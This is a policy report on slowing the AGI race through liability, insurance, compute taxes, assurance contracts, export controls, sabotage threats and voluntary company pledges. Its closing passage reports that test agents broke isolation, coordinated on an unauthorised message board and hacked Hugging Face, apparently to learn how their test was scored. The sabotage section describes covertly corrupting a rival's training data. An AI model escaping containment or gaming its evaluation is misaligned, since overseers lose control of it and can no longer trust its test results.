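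The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one developer waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. If one developer's waiting could lead the other to wait too, the size of the catastrophe would matter, as it does in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

Rivals could also share the gains by owning parts of each other. If each owned 40% of the other, a company that raced alone would get 3, the same as from mutual restraint. Actual stakes are smaller and one-way. Court filings reported in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic. With that stake, Google would get 3.42 from mutual restraint, but still 5 from racing alone. Much larger mutual stakes would probably alarm competition authorities, since companies that share most of their profits have little reason to compete on price or quality.

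A promise to share gains has to hold after the racer wins. If the racer has promised half its gains but thinks it may avoid paying, the promise deters it only if it believes the chance of having to pay is above 80%.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

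The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much OpenAI's promise might reduce the risk. When teams know each other's capabilities and consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level, or its chance of avoiding disaster, equals its lead over the second team. If three teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, the chance of disaster is 95%. If the second team withdraws, the chance falls only to 90%, because the third team is close behind. If the second team also helps the leader and raises its capability to 0.95, the chance falls to 75%. The promise would therefore reduce the risk more if several companies made it. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify and whether one is close to success, so a rival can't safely rely on the promise and slow down.

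### Liability for accidents

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were not careless. A tax on risk would be more direct, but Weil doubts that anyone could measure how much risk each decision by an AI company adds. Courts can more easily trace an actual harm to a particular system.

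Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a lone racer can lose no more than its prize of 5, and has a chance p of an accident that bankrupts it. It expects 5(1 − p), which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint if p is below 40%. That threshold is the same however many people the accident would kill. An essay in Noema uses the example of an AI that kills a million people to argue that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm.

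Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a small accident reveals the risk of a much larger one. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

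The punitive award is 200 times the compensation. American courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness, so Weil would prefer legislation to waiting for judges. The award also covers the risk only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and many companies could not pay that either.

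This system would not cover a catastrophe that had no smaller accident before it. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large risk, so he would base the damages partly on how closely the accident is connected to the large risk.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should only fill gaps until governments regulate AI, partly because it develops slowly and handles very large harms badly. Weil replies that legislators can settle the rules in advance and that regulators would have to estimate the same risks with less information. But in *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that a court could not hold a company responsible for intensifying a race. For example, a company would pay nothing if it published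 research that helped others catch up and a hurried rival then caused an accident.

Tan proposes that developers post a deposit before deployment and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Tan puts the necessary deposit at 2D, or 200 in the earlier example, and admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But 2D is the right amount only if developers lose the deposit only when the AGI fails. Under the proposal, they lose it for any uncertified deployment, so 2(1 − π)D is enough, or 40 in the example. Developers still couldn't post that much for the worst catastrophes, but the lower amount makes the idea more practical for smaller ones.

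### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require companies to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model, or set aside enough money itself, could not deploy it. Companies would therefore start paying for the risk before any accident happened.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions at least as much as the risk of bankruptcy. Trout doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. Trout would require insurance only for catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani say that such a mutual would enforce standards,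 review incidents and pool safety research. Because members would pay for one another's accidents, each would have a reason to object to a reckless rival. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the 2025 study.

Nuclear power provides the best evidence that this could work. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required power plants to carry insurance, limited their liability and had the government cover larger losses. Insurers formed a pool that inspects plants and charges more for riskier ones. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, the insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

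The pool limits its payouts, however, and its maximum cover has grown little since 1957 after inflation. Insurers have also overlooked some risks. Before September 2001 they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and that month's attacks cost them $32.5 billion. An AI catastrophe could likewise exceed the available cover or come from a risk that insurers had overlooked.

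Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar cap for AI developers, set well above what they could pay on their own. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes adding an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the largest ones. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public with the worst risks. He takes no position on whether a cap was right for nuclear power, but notes that regulators know how to make reactors safe, while nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

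Some insurers have started excluding AI risks from their policies, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, although start-ups and specialists are entering the market. The Trump administration favours liability over new safety rules, but legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Courts have little precedent for dividing responsibility between a developer and the customer who deploys its AI. In September 2026, US senators were considering whether to require large AI companies to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

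### Taxing compute or trading permits

A compute tax charges developers for racing, before anyone is harmed. Developers would report their training compute and pay a fixed amount per operation. Under a permit system, the regulator would set the total amount of training compute, issue permits for it and let developers trade them. Both systems need the same records and inspections as a compute cap.

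A tax would have to be very high to change a race. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A tax of ten times that cost would add $1.4 billion, or 0.14% of the value of a trillion-dollar company. A company that expects winning to raise its value by even 1% would pay. A tax may have almost no effect if the regulator misjudges the value of winning, while a fixed number of permits still limits total compute.

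If AI developers could trade compute permits, the one most eager to win the race would pay the most for them. If five companies each receive permits for 2 × 10^26 operations and one buys the rest, it can train a model with five times as much compute as before. Trading makes sense for carbon permits because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it. The regulator could limit how many compute permits each company may hold, but this would remove much of the benefit of trading.

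Emissions markets show that permits can work when regulators measure emissions accurately and issue few enough permits. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which opened in 1995, relied on monitors in power-plant chimneys and automatic fines. Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than half between 1990 and 2010, partly because of other rules. In Europe's carbon market, the price of a permit fell almost to zero in 2007 because governments had issued too many. Better algorithms would create a similar glut of compute permits, since each permit would allow more capability every year. No country has yet taxed training compute or issued tradable permits for it.

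### Pledges that bind only if rivals sign

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough others make it. Kickstarter, for example, charges a project's backers only if the project reaches its funding target. Suppose developers A and B can each pledge to hold back if the other signs too. If B signs, A's payoff is 3 if it signs and 1 if it refuses, because a refusal cancels the pledge and both race. If B refuses, A's payoff is 1 either way. Signing therefore can't hurt A, as long as signing has no other drawbacks and A doesn't slow down before B has signed.

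But A has no reason to sign if it expects B to refuse, so the pledge may stay unsigned. To solve this problem, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract in 1998, in which a sponsor pays those who sign if the pledge fails. If the payment is 0.2 and B refuses, A gets 1.2 by signing and 1 by refusing, so A should sign whatever B does. The same is true for B, and if both sign, the sponsor pays nothing. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found that such payments to early contributors made crowdfunding more likely to succeed, though crowdfunding backers risk far less than AI companies would.

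A conditional pledge is harder to design when there are more potential signers. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of signing, a pledge that needs all five has a 59% chance of taking effect. A pledge that needs only four has a 92% chance, but each developer may then hope to be the one that doesn't sign and stays free to race. A high requirement can also delay a pledge indefinitely. Since 2007, American states have been joining a compact to elect the president by popular vote, but it hasn't taken effect because its members still don't control the required 270 electoral votes.

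Once the pledge binds both developers, either one can still get 5 instead of 3 by breaking it. An assurance contract removes the fear of signing alone, but it needs a penalty above 2, or quick detection and a response, to stop signers from breaking it. Two companies could ask a court to enforce the contract if competition law allowed it. Some companies' safety policies and some proposed treaties contain similar conditions.

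### The self-funded matchmaker

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a matchmaking organisation that would arrange deals in which AI developers share compute, data or research. The developers would pay a fee for each deal, and the money would fund alignment research. The mechanism is meant to work without a regulator that can compel anyone. "Pigouvian" refers to Arthur Pigou, the economist who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to others. The proposal is a mathematical argument, and nobody has tested it in practice.

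Each deal makes developers more capable and so brings dangerous deployments closer. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from this acceleration. Let V₁ + V₂ be the combined value of the two developers' AI projects, and let a deal multiply it by k. The deal is worth (k − 1)(V₁ + V₂), and the fee is

2(k − 1)λe^(−λτ)D/μ,

where λ is the rate at which safety research makes progress, τ the time spent on it before deployment, μ the growth rate of the projects' value and D the cost of catastrophe. Because k − 1 appears in both expressions, it cancels, and the deal is worth the fee only if

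V₁ + V₂ > 2λe^(−λτ)D/μ.

Large developers may not meet the conditions for joining if the catastrophe is large, although Kapelko says they would meet them easily. With λ at 0.2 a year, τ at two years and μ at 0.5 a year, V₁ + V₂ must be more than 54% of D. Two projects worth $2 trillion together would therefore pay the fee only if the catastrophe cost less than about $3.7 trillion, a few per cent of one year's world output. The matchmaker could attract them with a lower fee, but would then be helping them accelerate without charging for the full harm.

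The budget claim is also weaker than it sounds, because the fees equal the added harm in money, but the research they pay for may not prevent that much harm. If λ starts at zero, the fee is also zero, so the fund cannot start growing without outside money or a fixed fee. Kapelko later argues that the fee would rise with the value of the developers' projects, which would help safety research keep up, but the formula has no term for project value.

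Kapelko proves that the fund would eventually stop developers from deploying at an expected loss, but the proof assumes that the loser of the race gets a share of the prize. With the earlier values of I = 10 and D = 100 and a loser's share of 10%, the chance that the AGI works must reach 98.75%, or 100% if the winner takes everything. Kapelko acknowledges that the fund can also backfire if its research makes AI more capable as well as safer. Above a certain level of this leakage, arranging more deals can't solve the problem.

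After the matchmaker has introduced two developers, they could make their next deal without it. Kapelko would exclude developers who do this from future deals, which works only if someone notices and the other members also refuse to deal with them. The scheme also doesn't require members to hold back. To deter racing in the original game, it would have to exclude racers, and the deals they lost would have to be worth more than 2. Another version, *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, lists as open problems state programmes that ignore the matchmaker and the lack of an agreed way to set the fee.

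### Outsiders and prizes that money can't match

If a government charges only its own developer 2.5 for racing, that developer holds back and gets 0 while its foreign rival races. The government could also charge foreign companies for access to its market, as the European Union is introducing a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement. This would affect a company that wants to sell AI services abroad, but not one that serves only its home market or a military programme.

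Every financial instrument is harder to use when the prize is military dominance. If that prize raises the value of racing alone from 5 to 50, the charge must exceed 47 to deter it, or the winner must hand over more than 94% of its gains. A country can share revenue and medicines, but it can't give a rival most of its military advantage and still keep that advantage. Tan accepts that a developer might forfeit its deposit for strategic dominance. Liability is weaker still, because many governments are immune from lawsuits, and Weil expects officials to respond more to political pressure than to damages that taxpayers would pay.

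## Export controls and threats of sabotage

Taxes and shared profits work only if a government has authority over both developers, or if the developers agree. A state can try two other approaches without its rival's consent. It can deny the rival the chips needed to race, as the United States does to China, or threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project if the project comes too close to giving the rival dominance.

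### How American chip controls work

Anyone who wants to sell a restricted chip to China needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's in Taiwan, make with American technology.

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800.

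| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Nvidia designs versions with slower links between chips. |
| October 2023 | New rules cover those versions too. Nvidia designs the weaker H20. |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. |
| 2025 | The Trump administration declines to enforce a worldwide licensing system. It blocks sales of the H20, then allows them again. |
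| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | The controls extend to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. |

The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Nvidia sent these chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason.

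The November rule restricts remote access to chips, which Chinese companies had been using legally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s, which could perform nearly 10^25 operations in a year under the assumptions used earlier, roughly the EU's compute threshold. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

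### Smuggled and rented chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the true number is very uncertain. The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026).

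After the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, more Chinese developers turned to renting chips, according to Parekh. Moonshot, for example, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and these chips were vital to training its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has since scrapped a $150 million deal to rent chips in Indonesia.

Renting had become a large source of computing power for China. The South China Morning Post, as relayed by the Russian site ServerNews in October 2026, put China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. If these estimates are right, the November rule threatens a larger source of computing power than all the 910Cs sold by March.

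### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The researchers counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The table compares their result with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, using figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

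| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13%. It also needs about two and a half times as much power and money for each unit of computing. China has plenty of electricity, so the cost and supply of chips matter more than the extra power. The controls delay a training run of 10^26 operations but don't prevent it. Horinger could complete one in 36 days if Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as H100s.

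*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. So even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers make in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

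Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. RAND estimates that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be tenfold (both cited in Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*).

The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with the G7 and its partners in models but far behind in chips and cloud computing. In October, according to Parekh, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the gap in models at three to six months. They thought it could widen to nine months if American companies stopped them from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying to prevent such training since September.

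If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a country with a ninth of its rival's compute should take about 15 months to match its rival's best model on its own. This calculation is rough, but China's lag of three to six months is far shorter, which suggests that Chinese developers have gained a great deal from copying models, renting compute and smuggling chips.

### A lead to spend, or a reason to catch up

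Supporters of the controls want to keep this lead because a country that is well ahead has time to be careful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that if China received three million H200s, its own factories could not match that much AI computing power before 2028 or 2029. In Gan's model, slowing the growth of the follower's compute also gives the leader more time.

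A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. A nine-month lead over China would not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from racing each other. Export controls could let the United States adopt a quota or waiting period without falling behind China, but it would still have to decide to adopt one. The more a government values its lead for military reasons, the less of that lead it will want to give up.

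Critics think the controls speed up China's effort to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, although its manufacturer still discards many faulty ones. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek also plans to order a large number of Huawei chips for a data centre of roughly one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

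The DeepSeek evidence is about answering users' questions, which is easier than training because it doesn't require thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Chinese companies are starting to train on domestic chips too. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

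This evidence partly supports both sides. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China. So for now, an Nvidia chip sold to China would mostly add to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. In the longer run, the controls guarantee customers for Huawei and give developers a reason to fix its software. Beijing would probably support Huawei even without the controls, since it has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips itself.

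The controls do little to encourage restraint in China, because they apply whether or not Chinese developers hold back. If they lower China's payoffs from racing and from restraint by the same amount, racing is as attractive relative to restraint as before. The United States could make restraint more attractive by offering to relax the controls in return for inspections. But China would have to believe the offer, and American policy on the H20 and H200 chips has changed several times in two years.

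Denying chips to China also makes a later agreement harder to verify, because it encourages Chinese buyers to smuggle chips or make their own, and inspectors would have the most trouble finding those chips.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that can't keep chips from a rival can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate other states. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expects this has little reason to try to build superintelligence alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

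The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies might read a developer's messages through an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Hackers could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which the developer might mistake for ordinary faults in a large training run. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The last would be wider hostilities.

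"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the default situation and needs no treaty, because data centres are so hard to protect. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still reach it during construction.

The payoffs used earlier show how reliable sabotage has to be to deter a bid. Suppose a successful bid is worth 5, holding back is worth 3 and a sabotaged bid is worth 1. If the chance of sabotage is q, a bid is worth 5 − 4q, so a state holds back when q is above 50%. If military dominance raises the prize to 50, q has to be above about 96%. The rival can deter the bid with less reliable sabotage if it also threatens violent retaliation. If a failed bid brings retaliation worth −50, a chance of about 47% is enough, but that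 retaliation might start a war.

### What the threat depends on

According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that states could detect a dangerous project early, agree on a red line or control escalation.

Satellites would reveal little about such a project, since even Epoch AI's estimate of Horinger's capacity has an almost fourfold range. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore rely on espionage, and want states to demand inspections under threat of sabotage. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was complying. Detection would also need to be quick. If AI made research ten times as fast, a project would make two and a half years of progress at the old pace in the three months a spy agency might take to confirm what was happening.

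The most natural red line is full recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. They distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that developers may move gradually from one to the other. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, so rivals have reason to strike early. It proposes a shared AI programme instead.

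A state's declared aims also cannot serve as the red line, because China would then already have had grounds for sabotage. The US government announced in 2025 that it was racing for global dominance in AI, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national-security agencies to speed up their use of it, as Klare reports.

It would also be hard to stop a project without doing much other damage. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business all use Colossus 2, so an attack on it would hit several companies and their customers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, but Colossus 2 is in Memphis. A developer that loses a data centre also still has its methods, and usually a copy of the model elsewhere. If each attack sets a project back two months and the attackers succeed twice a year, the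 project still makes eight months of progress a year, so the attacks slow it rather than stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would respond at each step, so that a cyberattack on a training run doesn't look like the start of a war. They also suggest an understanding not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. These measures would help, but they are agreements, and the second one requires each side to leave its most valuable buildings open to attack. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak on the most important point, which is whether a country can tell that it has been attacked. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run could fail because of sabotage or a software fault. A country that mistakes a fault for sabotage may retaliate when no one has attacked it.

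Proponents reply that MAIM describes the world as it is and can lead to cooperation and verification. Some evidence supports this, since governments do spy on one another, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. But Stuxnet targeted a much weaker country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Whether the threat slows the race

A credible threat would slow the race if states responded by staying below the red line. MAIM could be self-stabilising, because a successful attack returns the project to its earlier state and removes the reason for further attacks.

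But a state threatened with sabotage may respond by hurrying. Suppose a project faces a 10% chance of crippling sabotage each month. If it needs twelve months to reach superintelligence, it has a 28% chance of getting there undisturbed, but if it can finish in three months by skipping safety work, the chance rises to 73%. The state can also hide the project or spread it over many small sites, which makes verification harder. Covert sabotage adds another danger, because corrupted training data might produce an AI that still works but behaves less predictably.

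Export controls increase the risk of sabotage. The more they limit China's computing power, the more likely the United States is to reach superintelligence alone, the outcome that, under MAIM, China would use sabotage to prevent. With less computing power, China would also have less to lose if the United States retaliated against its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want controls mainly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, an aim the United States and China could share. But controls that hold China back conflict with deterrence, which works best when both sides are vulnerable.

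### Sharing the power to halt projects

Another proposal would give many states the power to monitor and halt AI projects. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute at a few remote sites, develop AI there and monitor how members used it. It would punish violations by withdrawing access first to its best models, then to all its advanced models and finally to computing power. Members would also hold remote off-switches that roughly 30% of them could trigger together. As a last resort, a state with the means could still bomb a site.

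The low threshold makes it hard for a great power to protect a dangerous project. If each of twenty members has an independent 50% chance of recognising the danger and being willing to act, there is a 98% chance that at least six will, but only a 41% chance that a majority will. In practice allies would vote together, so six allies could also shut down a harmless project, or threaten to do so to win concessions.

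This design would probably slow the race more than a standoff between two countries. Members would share the benefits of the AI, so they would have less reason to build their own, and a violator could regain access by complying again. But the design requires an agreement, and the main attraction of deterrence is that it doesn't need one. The United States and China would have to hand over most of their frontier compute, and the off-switches would need chips that don't exist yet.

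Supporters hope that countries such as France and Britain could start on their own, by forming a coalition and announcing in advance what would make them intervene. But a threat to disable an American project is believable only if the countries making it would risk a conflict with their most powerful ally.

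## Whether restraint by AI companies has held

AI companies have publicly promised restraint since 2023. Most of these promises included no inspections or penalties, so they show how well restraint lasts when a company can drop it at any time.

### The pause letter and the first pledges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no developer announced a pause, and a developer that wanted to pause still had no reason to think its rivals would. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Seven weeks after the letter, Google announced that it was training Gemini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5,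 but he didn't present this as a response to the letter.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made more modest promises to the White House. These promises, collected in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), covered managing AI's risks and did not limit how fast anyone could develop it. The companies agreed to security testing, partly by independent experts. But O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press reported at the time that the companies did not specify who would do the auditing or hold them accountable.

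Wang, Huang and colleagues later compared these promises with the public conduct of 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model files from theft was 17%. The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, so some companies may have done better than their scores suggest.

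OpenAI also promised in July 2023 to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. According to people who spoke to Fortune in 2024, the team doing this research never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Regular disclosures of how a company uses its chips, like those Larsen and Dean propose, could have revealed the shortfall much sooner.

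At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a policy setting limits beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those limits. This is the closest that most of the industry has come to promising a pause. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a policy by 2025. But each company chose its own limits, so it could keep the promise by setting them high.

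### Clauses that let a company relax

Several of these policies allow a company to lower its safeguards if its rivals have weaker ones.

| Policy | When the company may relax | Operative words | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate |
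| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | None specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other models or tools already make the same harm possible | counts only harm its model would "uniquely enable" | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "we may adjust our requirements" | OpenAI confirms the facts, announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |

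The argument for such clauses is that once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, one company's caution protects few people and may lose it customers. The clauses could also deter a rival from cutting corners on safety, since the rival would gain less if others did the same. But the rival would have to know about the clause and expect the company to use it, and none of the companies presents its clause as a threat.

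A clause that any rival can trigger also ties a company's safeguards to those of the least careful developer. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 41% with five rivals and 65% with ten. OpenAI limits the damage by requiring itself to stay more protective than the rival. If two companies both followed this rule, they could not drive each other's safeguards down. But a third company without the rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

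The companies also judge for themselves whether a rival's safeguards are weaker, although they can't see most of what the rival does. The clauses don't require a company to restore its safeguards once the rival improves, so a mistaken judgment could lower standards permanently.

### How the policies changed

Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly. The first version, from September 2023, allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly developing AI, and only in consultation with governments. A year later, the actions of an ordinary competitor could justify loosening it. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

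In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to TIME, Anthropic would consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports and more outside review, which make its conduct easier to judge but don't replace a commitment to stop.

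Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published its first one for the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

The policies themselves may also be too weak to prevent much. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The study assessed companies' written policies, not their conduct, and young industries rarely have mature safety rules. Even so, a company that followed its policy perfectly would fall far short of the criteria.

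### The break-in at Hugging Face

By mid-2026 the heads of some companies were asking for rules. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* was published with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies, and more people signed later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not promise to slow down themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the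 government gets involved.

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

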